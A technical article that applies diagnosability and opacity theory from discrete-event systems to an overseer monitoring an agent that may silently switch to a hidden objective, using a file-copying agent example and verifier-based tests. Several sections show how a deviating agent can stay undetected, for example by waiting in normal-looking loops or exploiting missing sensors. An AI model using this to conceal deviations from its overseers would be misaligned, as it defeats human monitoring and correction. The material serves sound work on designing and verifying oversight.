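# Formal limits on detecting a concealed agent objective from partial observations

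## The overseer, the agent and what can be seen

A discrete-event system moves between separate states when events occur, such as a valve opening, a message arriving or a program writing to a file. Since the early 1990s, control engineers and computer scientists have worked out what an outside observer can infer about such a system while seeing only some of its events. Their theory applies to overseeing an agent that has an assigned task but may at some point begin to pursue a different objective and conceal the change. The overseer sees part of what the agent does and wants to know whether this has happened.

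Two properties from the theory give exact answers. A system is *diagnosable* if the overseer becomes certain of every departure from the assigned task within a fixed number of further events, and *opaque* if the overseer can never become certain of any departure. A system can also have neither property. In every case, the analysis starts from the same model of agent and observer, which needs only a little set notation.

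### Where the theory came from

Diagnosis was studied first, for use in cars and heating systems. Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis (2018), in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems*, date the start to 1992. Lin spent that summer at Ford, and Kasim Sinnamohideen of Johnson Controls, a heating and ventilation company, began a sabbatical year at the University of Michigan. Ford wanted vehicles to find their own component faults on the road, for instance in the exhaust gas recirculation system. Johnson Controls wanted the same for buildings, where a technician often cannot reach the broken part. Both settings had few sensors, so faults had to be inferred from a model of the system and a handful of readings. Sinnamohideen argued for coarse models built from discrete transitions, which suit abrupt failures such as a stuck valve or a pump that will not switch off.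 In 1995, Meera Sampath, Sinnamohideen and three co-authors published the definition of diagnosability that the field still uses. They modelled the fault as an event that no sensor registers and that the observer can detect only through its consequences, an approach that carries over directly to a concealed objective.

Opacity grew out of computer security about ten years later. Mazaré introduced it in 2004 for the analysis of cryptographic protocols. *Modelling Opacity Using Petri Nets* (Bryans, Koutny and Ryan, 2005) extended it to systems in general, using Petri nets, a graphical formalism in which tokens move between places. Saboori and Hadjicostis then formulated a version for finite automata, and *Opacity generalised to transition systems* (Bryans, Koutny, Mazaré and colleagues, 2008) extended the property beyond Petri nets. Opacity typically applies where some information may leak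 and some may not. In a secret ballot, for example, an observer may learn that a person voted, but must not learn how. Lafortune and colleagues paraphrase the property as "plausible deniability", meaning that for every run of the system that involves the secret, there is a run that does not involve it and looks the same from outside.

In the opacity literature, the observer is the adversary. Yin (2026), in *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, calls this observer a passive intruder, and a system is opaque if the intruder never learns the secret. If an overseer takes the intruder's place, the mathematics stays the same but opacity becomes a failure, because the agent can deviate without any overseer ever establishing that it did. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, treats diagnosis and opacity as dual problems about what an observer can know, which makes this reversal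 easier to follow. Both works discuss faults, secrets and intruders, but neither claims that a fault or secret can represent the moment when an agent leaves its assigned objective. That interpretation is an application of their theory.

### A finite model of the agent

Yin (2019), in the tutorial *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, models the system as a finite automaton

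G = (X, Σ, δ, X₀).

X is a finite set of states and Σ is a finite set of events. The transition function δ takes a state and an event and returns the set of possible next states; it is undefined if the event cannot occur in that state. X₀ is the set of possible starting states. A *run* is a finite sequence of events that the automaton can produce by following transitions from a starting state, and L(G), the language of G, is the set of all runs.

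Because δ returns a set, the same event in the same state can lead to different states. The difference may represent an internal choice by the agent or something the modeller does not know. Bollig calls a model of the second kind a gray box and warns that it may contain runs the real system could never produce.

The automaton specifies only what can happen, without motives or probabilities. A statement about all its runs therefore covers both an agent that chooses its moves to escape notice and one that drifts off its task by accident.

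A small file-handling agent will serve as the running example. Its assigned job is to read a file, write a result and log the action, over and over. At the start of any round it may silently switch to another objective, for which it makes copies of the files it reads. It has seven states, starts in state 0, and has these transitions:

- Normal cycle: 0 –read→ 1 –write→ 2 –log→ 0
- Unseen switch: 0 –h→ 3
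- Hidden cycle: 3 –read→ 4 –copy→ 5 –log→ 6 –write→ 3

The event h is the deviation. After h, the agent copies each file and also logs before it writes, whereas in the normal cycle it writes before it logs. No transition leads from the hidden cycle back to the normal one, so "h has occurred" is equivalent to "the agent is now in state 3, 4, 5 or 6". Faults have been represented both ways, by groups of states in Lin's early work at Ford and by events in the Michigan group's work. If an agent could return to its assigned task after deviating, a modeller who wanted the state to record the deviation would have to duplicate the normal states, with one copy for "never deviated" and one for "deviated and came back".

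A slightly larger agent, the *waiting variant*, has one more loop:

- Waiting loop: 3 –read→ 7 –write→ 8 –log→ 3

After the switch, this agent can keep behaving normally for any length of time. In state 3, the read event may now lead to state 4, where the agent copies the file, or to state 7, where it writes and logs as assigned. The states that follow a deviation are 3 to 8.

### What reaches the overseer

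The set of events Σ splits into a set Σₒ of events the overseer can observe, called its *sensor set*, and a set Σᵤₒ of events it cannot. In the running example and the waiting variant, the overseer sees read, write, log and copy, and misses only h, unless a different sensor set is specified.

The *projection* P maps a run to what the overseer sees of it, by erasing every unobservable event and keeping the rest in order. Yin's 2019 tutorial defines it one event at a time. The projection of the empty run is empty, and for a run s followed by an event σ,

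P(sσ) = P(s)σ if σ is observable, and P(sσ) = P(s) if it is not.

Suppose an agent completes one normal round, switches, then reads and copies a file. Its run is read, write, log, h, read, copy, and the run's projection is read, write, log, read, copy.

The projection leaves no gap where it removes an event, but other conventions exist. In Bollig's notes, time moves in steps, and the observer registers every step, even if only as a blank. One example there is a system that emits a signal p at every step forever, except that an error may take up a single step, during which p is absent. An observer who counts steps notices the blank and knows that the error has happened. Under the projection the blank disappears, so the faulty and clean runs both appear as an endless series of p's, and the observer can never tell them apart. Likewise, an overseer who registered a blank whenever h occurred would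 detect h at once. An overseer who works from a projection has no clock tied to the agent's steps, and adding one to the model can change what the overseer is able to detect.

Besides erasing events, observation can make different events look the same. Bryans, Koutny and Ryan model this by letting several events produce the same label, as when an eavesdropper notices that an encrypted message was sent but cannot read it. Yin's 2026 overview allows any mapping from runs to strings of observation symbols, with the projection as the simple and widely studied case.

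### Runs that look alike

Suppose two runs s and t have the same projection, P(s) = P(t), and only s contains the deviation. The overseer's method can use only the observed string, so a deterministic rule that raises an alarm on s also raises a false alarm on t. A randomized rule raises an alarm with equal probability on both. Greater intelligence or computing power does not help the overseer tell the two runs apart.

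This is the central idea of the whole theory, and it turns a question about the overseer's skill into one about the agent's possible runs. For an observation α, consider the set of all runs that would have produced it:

P⁻¹(α) ∩ L(G).

Lafortune and colleagues describe this set as the best estimate of what the system could have done. The overseer can be certain of a deviation exactly when every run in the set contains h. Even a very unlikely run without h rules out certainty.

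An overseer can sometimes resolve an ambiguity by waiting. In the running example, the runs "read" and "h, read" look the same, but the next observable event is write after the first and copy after the second, so the ambiguity lasts for only one observation. In the waiting variant, it can last indefinitely. An agent that completes n normal-looking rounds of read, write and log may have moved through states 0, 1 and 2 without deviating, or it may have taken h at the start and spent all n rounds in the waiting loop. The two runs have equal projections for every n, so the overseer learns nothing more about h by watching more of these rounds.

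Better analysis cannot help an overseer in that position. The overseer can add a sensor that could separate runs that used to look alike, restrict the agent's actions in a way that could remove one of the two runs from L(G), or accept a probabilistic judgement instead of certainty.

### The state estimate and its update

The set of runs behind an observation grows without limit as the observation gets longer, and nobody would want to store it. The overseer can track something smaller. The *state estimate* after an observation α is the set of states the agent could be in at that moment:

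X̂(α) = { x ∈ X : some run s ends in x and P(s) = α }.

The states of the running example record whether h has occurred, so the overseer can use the estimate to determine whether the agent has deviated. If all the states in the estimate are in {3, 4, 5, 6}, the agent has certainly deviated. If they are all in {0, 1, 2}, it has not deviated yet. If the estimate contains states from both sets, the overseer cannot tell.

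Computing the estimate takes one starting step and one rule. At the start, the overseer takes the initial states and adds every state that the agent could have reached from them through unobservable events alone. When an observable event σ arrives and the current estimate is q, the new estimate is

{ x′ : x′ ∈ δ(x, σw) for some x ∈ q and some string w of unobservable events },

where w may be empty. In words, the overseer moves every state in q along σ, drops the states in which σ could not have occurred, and adds whatever the agent could then have reached unseen.

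In the running example the agent starts in 0 and may already have taken h, so the first estimate is {0, 3}. The overseer then sees read, which leads from state 0 to 1 and from state 3 to 4. No unobservable event is possible from 1 or 4, so the estimate becomes {1, 4}. If write follows, the estimate shrinks to {2}, because only state 1 permits write, and the overseer knows that the agent is still on its assigned task. The next log takes the agent back to 0, where it may immediately have taken h, so the estimate is {0, 3} again. If copy had followed the first read instead, the estimate would have become {5}. It would then cycle through {6}, {3}, {4} and {5}, and the overseer would remain certain that the agent had deviated.

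| Observed so far | Estimate, running example | Estimate, waiting variant |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | {0, 3} | {0, 3} |
| read | {1, 4} | {1, 4, 7} |
| read, write | {2} | {2, 8} |
| read, write, log | {0, 3} | {0, 3} |
| read, copy | {5} | {5} |

In the waiting variant, the overseer can no longer rule out deviation after write, because a deviating agent in state 8 would have produced the same record. Every estimate includes both normal and deviating states as long as the record shows only normal rounds, but a single copy still reveals that the agent is deviating.

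The unobservable tail w matters more when the sensor set is smaller. Suppose the overseer in the running example cannot see copy. After read, the agent is in state 1 or 4, or it may have made its copy from 4 and moved to 5, so the estimate is {1, 4, 5}. If write comes next, the estimate is {2}. If log comes next, the estimate is {6}, and the overseer has detected the deviation without seeing the copy, because log came directly after read.

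The update loses no information about the agent's current state, because any run that produces the observation α followed by σ consists of a run that produces α, then σ, then a tail of unobservable events, and the update rule follows exactly these steps. An overseer who keeps only the current estimate can therefore judge where the agent is now as well as one who keeps the full record. Updating the estimate while the agent runs also takes little computation, since the number of steps per update is polynomial in the size of the model. Computing all possible estimates in advance, as an automaton whose states are themselves estimates, can take exponentially many steps, according to Yin's tutorial.

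Later observations can also narrow the overseer's estimate of an earlier state. In the running example, the overseer's estimate just after the event read is {1, 4}. If copy follows, the overseer can rule out state 1 for that earlier moment, because copy cannot occur in state 1. Yin calls the result a delayed state estimate. The overseer computes it by taking the earlier estimate and keeping only the states from which the later observations were possible.

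### Standing assumptions

The overseer knows the complete model G, including the hidden cycle and the existence of h, but not which run is under way. Bryans, Koutny and Ryan make this assumption about their adversary and compare it to Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, by which a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. The assumption is cautious for someone protecting a secret, because it is their worst case, but it is the best case for an overseer. If an overseer with the complete model cannot tell two runs of the real agent apart, neither can an overseer with the same sensors and a poorer model. A finding that a deviation can stay hidden therefore also holds for less informed overseers. A finding that the overseer will detect the deviation may not hold if the model is incomplete. If the model omits an innocent run that the agent can produce, the overseer may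 feel certain that the agent has deviated and be wrong. Agents for which nobody has a model are a separate problem.

The overseer also remembers everything it has seen, in order. To judge the agent's present state, it only has to keep its current estimate, which already includes all the relevant information from past observations.

The overseer only watches the agent and does not interrupt it, set it test tasks or choose inputs to provoke a revealing response. This assumption puts the overseer at a disadvantage, because intervening can sometimes expose a difference between two runs that look the same from observation alone. An impossibility result for a passive overseer therefore does not rule out detection by one that intervenes.

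Yin's tutorial adds two conditions that it describes as standard. The first is that every state has at least one outgoing event, so the agent never stops. The second is that no cycle consists only of unobservable events, so the agent cannot run for ever without producing an observable one. Together they guarantee that an overseer who keeps waiting keeps receiving observations. Both example agents satisfy these conditions. Their only unobservable event is h, and the next event after it is always read.

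### The vocabulary of cost

Questions about diagnosability and opacity vary widely in how hard they are to compute, and complexity theory classifies problems by this difficulty. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly; the standard example is deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever halt.

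A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. It was still open in December 2026, when *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, ranked it as the biggest open problem in mathematics. Hardness here concerns the worst instances of a problem. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), an earlier post on the same blog, advises treating NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, since existing tools can solve or closely approximate many instances that come up in practice.

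## Choosing what the overseer must be able to conclude

An overseer may need to detect every deviation, or only those that lead to a forbidden act. It may also need to confirm when an agent has done nothing wrong. Someone has to choose among these requirements before testing, because the same agent observed with the same sensors can meet one and fail another.

### Diagnosability and opacity

Let X_F be the set of states that the agent can occupy only after deviating, which is {3, 4, 5, 6} in the running example. Zhao, Yin and Li (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, define diagnosability through the state estimate. A system is diagnosable if

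there is a number n such that, for every run s that ends with the first deviation and every continuation t of s with |P(t)| ≥ n, X̂(P(st)) ⊆ X_F.

In words, once the agent has deviated and the overseer has seen n more events, only deviating states remain in the estimate. The definition fixes n before the run, so the same n must work for every run. In the running example, n = 2 works because the second event after h is always copy, which reveals the deviation. This holds however many normal rounds come before h.

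Equivalently, a system fails to be diagnosable exactly when it has two infinite runs with the same projection, one containing the deviation and the other not. If such a pair exists, an overseer watching the deviating run can never rule out the clean one. Zhao and colleagues prove the converse by counting pairs of states. If no bound n works, some deviating run and some clean run look alike for more than |X|² + 1 observations after the deviation. There are only |X|² pairs of states, so the two runs must return to an earlier pair, and both can then repeat the steps in between forever. The waiting variant has nine states, so a pair must repeat within 82 observations.

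Opacity has a different form. A system is opaque if

for every run s in L(G) that contains the deviation, there is a run t in L(G) that does not, with P(s) = P(t).

Diagnosability is a condition on all pairs of runs, while opacity requires that each deviating run have a normal run that produces the same observations, which makes opacity harder to test. The running example becomes opaque if the overseer sees only read and write. Both cycles then appear as read, write, read, write, so every estimate contains a normal state.

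Bollig writes both properties as statements about knowledge. In his notation, Kφ means that φ holds on every run that agrees with what the overseer has observed so far. Pφ means that φ held at some time up to now, X^D φ that φ will hold D steps from now, and Gφ that φ holds at every time. (The letters G, P and X are temporal operators here, unrelated to the automaton, the projection and the set of states.) With e for the deviation and s for the secret event, the two properties are:

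- Diagnosable with delay D: G(e → X^D K P e)
- Opaque: G ¬K P s

The first formula means that whenever e occurs, the overseer knows D steps later that it has occurred. The second means that the overseer never knows that s has occurred. Bollig's overseer registers every step, so D counts the agent's steps, whereas n in the definition above counts observable events.

The knowledge formula also determines what an alarm system could achieve. In *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) consider alarm rules that depend only on the overseer's record. They prove that a system is diagnosable with delay D exactly when some such rule never raises a false alarm and sounds continuously once D steps have passed since any deviation.

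### Systems that are neither

If a system is not diagnosable, at least one deviating run can stay hidden forever, and if it is opaque, all of them can. Many systems are neither diagnosable nor opaque, including the waiting variant, even when the overseer sees every event except h. The overseer never catches an agent that stays in the waiting loop, but it catches one that copies a file immediately.

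| Agent | Visible events | Diagnosable? | Opaque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | read, write, log, copy | yes, n = 2 | no |
| Waiting variant | read, write, log, copy | no | no |
| Running example | read, write | no | yes |

*Existential Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems with State Observations* (Huang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) names a property that covers this middle ground. A system is *existentially opaque* if at least one secret path looks the same to the observer as some non-secret path. The paper's example is a robot that moves among four regions, q₁ to q₄, where q₂ is secret. The observer sees the signal O₁ when the robot is in q₁ or q₃, and O₂ when it is in q₂ or q₄. If the robot takes the path q₁, q₂, q₄, the observer sees O₁, O₂, O₂. No other path gives this sequence, so the observer knows that the robot has visited q₂. If the robot first waits one step in q₁, its path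 q₁, q₁, q₂ gives O₁, O₁, O₂. The non-secret path q₁, q₃, q₄ gives the same sequence, so the system is existentially opaque.

The robot's observer sees signals from states instead of events, but the same idea applies. For infinite runs with h as the secret, existential opacity holds exactly when diagnosability fails. For finite runs, it is a much weaker condition. Even the fully observed running example meets it, because "h, read" looks the same as "read" until the next event.

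Huang and colleagues consider a controller that chooses the robot's path and so needs only one hidden path. An agent that deliberately conceals its objective also needs only one. A proof that the agent is not opaque should therefore give the overseer little comfort, since the deviations the overseer could establish may be ones that a careful agent would avoid. Diagnosability rules out every run that stays hidden forever, whether the agent found it by planning or by luck.

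### Adopting an objective or acting on it

So far the deviation has been h, the moment when the agent adopts its hidden objective. An overseer could instead treat the first copy as the deviation, and so look for the act rather than the change of objective. The modeller can choose either definition, but in the waiting variant the two give opposite results.

Suppose the overseer of the waiting variant sees read, write and log, but not copy. As in the running example with these sensors, a log directly after a read reveals the unseen copy, because the waiting loop also puts a write between the two. The act is therefore diagnosable with n = 1. The adoption is not diagnosable, because the agent can take h and then stay in the waiting loop.

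To apply the formal definition to the act, the modeller has to change the automaton slightly. An agent in state 3 may or may not have already copied a file, so the state alone does not show whether the act has happened. The modeller can fix this by splitting each of states 3, 4, 7 and 8 into one version for before the first copy and one for after it, which increases the number of states from nine to 13. Zhao and colleagues assume the modeller has already done this, which loses no generality.

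The better definition depends on how much damage the agent's first act on its hidden objective can do. If the overseer can reverse one unauthorised copy, detection one event later may be good enough, and an agent that never acts on that objective may do no harm. If the first act is irreversible, the overseer needs a warning beforehand.

The property for that case is *predictability*, which Zhao and colleagues define as the overseer reaching a point, before any deviation, where every state in its estimate leads inevitably to a deviation. Predictability can fail even when detection is immediate. In the fully observed running example, with the first copy as the deviation, states 3 and 4 lead inevitably to a copy. But before the first copy, the estimate is always {0, 3}, {1, 4} or {2}, and each contains a state from which the agent may stay loyal forever, so the overseer has no warning of the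 copy even though it sees it happen.

### Matching the secret to a moment in time

An agent may have had its hidden objective from the start, hold it only for a while, or be heading for a target it has not yet reached. The opacity literature has a separate notion for each case. For each notion, the modeller marks a set X_S of secret states, and the system is opaque in that sense if the observer can never be certain of the fact in the table's last column. The table applies these notions to oversight by pairing each with a kind of hidden objective.

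| Hidden objective | Notion of opacity | What the observer can never establish |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed from the start | Initial-state | The agent started in a secret state |
| Held now | Current-state | The agent is in a secret state |
| Held recently | K-step | The agent was in a secret state at a particular moment within the last K observations |
| Held at any time in the past | Infinite-step | The agent was in a secret state at a particular moment, however long ago |
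| A target not yet reached | Pre-opacity | The agent will reach a secret state, K or more steps in advance |

The K in the table is a number and has nothing to do with the knowledge operator.

To represent an objective fixed from the start, the modeller can drop h from the running example and let the agent begin in either state 0 or state 3. The secret is then that the agent started in state 3. An overseer who sees read and then copy can conclude this, so this version is not initial-state opaque.

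When the deviation is permanent and the states record it, as with h in both example agents, the current estimate determines whether the overseer knows of it, so current-state opacity is equivalent to the formula G ¬K P s. If the secret is temporary, current-state opacity protects less, because later events can expose an earlier state. *K-Step Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (2021) presents K-step opacity as the remedy. Yang and Yin (2020), in *Secure Your Intention*, define it by requiring that whenever a run s ends in a secret state and a continuation t adds at most K observations, there is a run s′t′ with P(s′) = P(s) and P(t′) = P(t) in which s′ ends in a non-secret state. Setting K = 0 gives current-state opacity, and requiring the condition for every K gives infinite-step opacity.

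The fully observed waiting variant shows the difference. Suppose the only secret state is 4, where the agent has just read a file that it is about to copy. The overseer's estimate is never {4} alone, because a waiting agent in state 7 would have produced the same record, so the system is current-state opaque for this secret. But as soon as the overseer sees copy, it knows that the agent was in state 4 one observation earlier, so the system is not 1-step opaque.

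According to *K-Step Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, an automaton with n states that is opaque for 2ⁿ − 2 steps is infinite-step opaque, so "however long ago" has a limit in a finite automaton. For the nine-state waiting variant, the limit is 510 steps. *Comparing the Notions of Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems* (2021) provides polynomial-time translations among the notions about the present and the past, so an overseer can choose among these notions based on their meaning and still use the same tools.

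Yang and Yin introduced pre-opacity for secrets about the future. In their example, a robot wants to attack a location without giving the defenders time to prepare. On the shortest route, the first visible action reveals the target two steps before the robot arrives. A longer route produces the same observations as a path that need not end in an attack, so the observer stays uncertain until the robot reaches the target.

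Pre-opacity has two versions. Under *instant* pre-opacity, the observer can never identify a step, at least K steps ahead, at which the system is certain to be in a secret state. Under *trajectory* pre-opacity, the observer cannot even be certain, K steps ahead, that the system will visit a secret state at some point. The trajectory version is stronger because it also protects against an observer who does not need to know the exact time.

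In the fully observed waiting variant, let the target be state 5, which the agent enters by copying a file. The overseer sees every copy but can never foresee one, because a deviating agent can always wait. The system has both versions of pre-opacity for K = 1. In the running example, the overseer cannot foresee the first copy either, but the agent's path is fixed after that, so the overseer can predict each later copy four events ahead. The running example is thus neither predictable nor pre-opaque. Yang and Yin point out the same gap between the two properties: trajectory pre-opacity requires that no secret visit be foreseeable, whereas a system fails to be predictable if even one fault is unforeseeable.

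*On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a limit M on how far ahead the overseer predicts. Its version of predictability requires the overseer to foresee every fault at least K steps ahead, and every alarm to precede a fault by at most M steps. The paper also defines anonymity among m possible targets, which requires that if the system might reach one target at a given step between K and M steps ahead, it might also reach any of the others at that step. An overseer could then be certain that the agent is pursuing one of several hidden targets and still not know which one to protect.

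### Bounded and unbounded delay

Diagnosability requires a single bound on detection time that holds for all deviations. A weaker requirement is that the overseer eventually detects each deviation, however long that takes. Bollig uses four small systems to show that the two requirements differ. Each system can emit the signal p forever without an error occurring. The overseer can see p and a second signal r, but not the error.

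| System | What a run with an error looks like | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | p up to and including the error step, one more p, then r for ever | 2 steps after the error |
| S₂ | p for ever | never |
| S₃ | p for ever, except for a blank at the error step | at once |
| S₄ | p up to and including the error step, any finite number of further p's, then r for ever | always, but with no bound |

In S₄ the overseer detects every error, because r eventually follows every error and never occurs without one. But for any delay D, some run continues with p for more than D steps after the error, so S₄ is not diagnosable.

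S₄ can exist only because Bollig's automata have an extra condition that excludes some infinite runs, in this case those that emit p forever after an error. The automata used for the file-handling agents have no such condition, so any loop in them can repeat forever. By the state-counting argument above, eventual detection in these automata implies a bound.

If the modeller assumed that an agent in the waiting loop must eventually copy a file, the waiting variant would behave like S₄, and the overseer would catch every deviating agent in the end. But no finite record of normal rounds can confirm or refute this assumption about how long the agent will wait. The assumption also would not help an overseer who has to decide today whether to keep trusting the agent.

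### Clearing the agent

Opacity as defined so far is one-sided. It prevents the overseer from knowing that the secret event has occurred, but the overseer may still know that it has not. Bollig suggests a system with confidential files, where observers may follow general activity such as logins as long as they can never be sure that someone has opened a confidential file. *Two-sided opacity* rules out both kinds of certainty:

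G ¬(K P s ∨ K ¬P s).

If the secret event can occur only at the second step and leaves no visible trace, the system is one-sided opaque, because the overseer can never establish that the event occurred. It is not two-sided opaque, because after the first step the overseer knows that the event has not happened yet. Bollig recommends two-sided opacity for sensitive facts such as a person's health status, where a confirmed "no" also reveals something. Two-sided opacity is worse for oversight, because the overseer can neither establish that an agent has deviated nor rule it out.

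Clearing an agent usually takes time, just as detecting a deviation does. Bollig calls a system *negatively diagnosable* with delay D if, whenever the agent has stayed loyal, the overseer knows that it was still loyal D steps ago. As a formula, this is

X^D G(H¬e → K Y^D H¬e),

where H means "at every time up to now" and Y^D means "D steps ago". The initial X^D skips the first D steps, when there is not yet a moment D steps ago to certify.

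Bollig proves that, for a single overseer and a fixed D, this property is equivalent to diagnosability with delay D. The proof shows that if either property fails, so does the other:

- Suppose detection fails. Then some run deviates at a time j, and at time j + D a loyal run still looks the same. An overseer watching the loyal run at that time cannot certify that the agent was loyal at time j, so clearing fails too.
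- Suppose clearing fails. Then at some time k + D a loyal run looks the same as a run that deviated at a time j no later than k. Cut both runs off at time j + D. Because the overseer's record grows one step at a time, the shortened runs still look alike. The first is still loyal, and the second deviated exactly D steps ago without the overseer being able to know it, so detection fails.

Wang, Yoo and Lafortune earlier proved the equivalence for overseers who do not register unseen events. Their result concerns whether some bound exists, while Bollig's holds for each particular D.

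By the equivalence, bounded detection also lets an overseer certify that part of the past was free of errors. In the fully observed running example, an overseer that sees a normal record can always certify that the agent was still loyal two observations ago. In S₄, the overseer eventually detects every error, but while it sees only p, it cannot certify any part of the past as error-free. The same is true of the waiting variant, however many normal rounds the overseer has seen.

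The second half of the proof requires a single record that can be shortened. Bollig and colleagues show that the equivalence no longer holds when several overseers see different events and any one of them reaching the conclusion is enough.

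## Testing whether every deviation will be detected

Diagnosability fails exactly when a deviating run and a clean run can produce the same visible record forever. An agent has infinitely many runs, so nobody can compare them pair by pair. The standard test runs two copies of the model side by side, allows only moves that keep their visible records equal, and searches the resulting finite graph for a loop in which one copy has deviated and the other has not.

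### Building the verifier

*A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2001) gave the first polynomial-time test for diagnosability. Yoo and Lafortune followed in 2002 with an automaton they called a *verifier*, and Yin calls the same kind of structure a twin plant. The versions differ in detail, and the one below follows Cassez and Tripakis's 2008 construction, which *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) restates. In this version, only one of the two copies can deviate.

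Each state of the verifier is a pair (x, y), where x is the position of a copy that may deviate and y the position of a copy that never takes h. Because "copy" is also an event in the running example, call them the deviating twin and the normal twin. From (x, y), the verifier has three kinds of move:

- If σ is observable and possible from both x and y, both twins take it.
- If σ is unobservable, the deviating twin may take it alone.
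- If σ is unobservable and is not h, the normal twin may take it alone.

The verifier has no transition for an observable event that only one twin can produce, because that event would make the records differ. Every path through the verifier is therefore a pair of runs with equal projections, the second without h, and every such pair appears as a path.

Call a pair *mixed* if x is a deviating state and y a normal one. Once the deviating twin has taken h, all later pairs are mixed, because neither twin can change sides after that. The test has three steps:

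1. Start from every pair of starting states and collect all the pairs that the verifier can reach.
2. Keep only the mixed pairs and the moves between them.
3. Look for a cycle in which the deviating twin moves at least once. If there is one, the system is not diagnosable. If there is none, it is.

Step 3 can use a standard algorithm to divide the graph into groups of nodes that can all reach one another, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. A suitable cycle exists exactly when one of these groups contains a move by the deviating twin.

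### The running example under two sensor sets

Suppose the overseer of the file-handling agent sees only read and write. Both twins start in state 0. The deviating twin takes h unseen, which gives the pair (3, 0), and the verifier continues like this:

| Pair (deviating, normal) | Next move | Overseer sees |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | both twins read | read |
| (4, 1) | the deviating twin copies the file | nothing |
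| (5, 1) | the deviating twin logs | nothing |
| (6, 1) | both twins write | write |
| (3, 2) | the normal twin logs | nothing |

The last move leads back to (3, 0). In one lap, the deviating twin makes four moves and the normal twin makes three, and the overseer records a read and a write, as in any normal round. The agent can repeat the lap forever, so the overseer never detects the deviation.

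If the overseer can also see log, the twins stay in step until h occurs, so every deviation begins at (3, 0). From there both twins read, and the deviating twin then copies the file unseen, which leads to (5, 1). The search stops there because the deviating twin can only log and the normal twin can only write, and since both events are visible, no move keeps the records equal. The verifier can therefore reach only these three mixed pairs. They contain no cycle, so the system is diagnosable. The overseer becomes certain when the agent logs, which is the third event after the switch and the second that the overseer sees.

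Adding a sensor for copy does not help in the waiting variant. Even with every event except h visible, the verifier can go from (3, 0) to (7, 1) on read, to (8, 2) on write, and back to (3, 0) on log. The deviating twin moves at every step of this cycle, so the variant still fails the test.

### Why a cycle settles the question

If the search finds a cycle, the path to it describes a deviating run and a clean run with the same record. Each lap of the cycle extends both runs, keeps their records equal, and adds at least one event to the deviating run. So for any deadline of n events, n laps produce a deviation that still can't be distinguished from the clean run by its record when the deadline passes.

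The converse follows from counting pairs, as in the earlier argument about infinite runs, but here only the mixed pairs matter. Let N be the number of possible mixed pairs, which is the number of deviating states times the number of normal states. If no deadline works, some deviating run stays ambiguous for N events after h. The verifier then passes through N + 1 mixed pairs, one just after h and one after each of those events, so some pair occurs twice. The deviating twin moves between these two occurrences, so the cycle is of the required kind.

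The second half works only because the model is finite. With infinitely many states, two runs could produce the same observations forever without revisiting a pair of states, and a search for cycles would miss them.

In this argument, the deadline for detection is counted in agent events, as in Yin's definition of diagnosability, whereas the definition given earlier uses the overseer's observations. If the model has no cycle of unobservable events, at most |X| − 1 of them can occur between two observations, so a deadline of either kind implies one of the other.

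### How soon detection comes

By the same counting, no deviation can stay ambiguous for N events when the test passes, so the overseer is certain by the Nth event after the switch. The running example has four deviating and three normal states, so N = 4 × 3 = 12 for every sensor set that passes. Counting all pairs of states instead of only the mixed ones would give a looser limit of 7 × 7 = 49.

Even the bound of 12 is higher than the exact delay here. The exact delay is the number of moves the deviating twin makes along the longest path through the reachable mixed pairs, plus one for the event that exposes the agent. If the mixed pairs contain no cycle, computing it takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

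| Agent | Visible events | Mixed pairs reached | When the overseer is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | read, write | 5 of 12 | never |
| Running example | read, write, log | 3 of 12 | third event after h |
| Running example | read, write, log, copy | 2 of 12 | second event after h |
| Waiting variant | read, write, log, copy | 4 of 18 | only if the agent copies a file |

### What the test costs

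A model with |X| states has at most |X|² pairs, so the graph stays manageable for models of moderate size. Jiang and colleagues report that the running time of their version grows with the fourth power of the number of states and linearly with the number of fault types. An overseer who suspects several hidden objectives can therefore test for each in turn with little extra computation. *Diagnosability Verification for Automata and Petri Nets* (Miao, Jančar and colleagues, 2026) reports that later versions reduced the fourth power to a square. For a thousand states, ignoring constants, this reduces the number of steps from a trillion to a million.

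Miao and colleagues also give a reason to think that the quadratic running time cannot be improved much. They use the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether two lists of n binary vectors contain an orthogonal pair, meaning one vector from each list that never both have a 1 in the same position. Researchers conjecture that no algorithm is substantially faster than comparing all n² pairs. Miao and colleagues turn the lists into an automaton. For each vector in the first list, one part of the automaton emits that vector, takes the fault and then emits anything at all. For each vector in the second list, a fault-free part emits any vector orthogonal to it and then anything at all. A faulty run has a permanent clean double exactly when the lists contain an orthogonal pair. The automaton's size grows only in proportion to the lists, so a test substantially faster than quadratic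 would refute the conjecture.

Memory is an even smaller obstacle. *NL* is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve by guessing, using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. *The Complexity of Diagnosability and Opacity Verification for Petri Nets* classifies diagnosability for finite-state systems as NL-complete. An algorithm can guess a path through the verifier one move at a time, storing only the current pair and one earlier pair to which the path must return. In a system with a million states, each state takes 20 bits to name, so the two pairs take 80. Finding such a path confirms that the system is *not* diagnosable. Because NL is closed under swapping yes and no answers, deciding that a system is diagnosable is also in NL.

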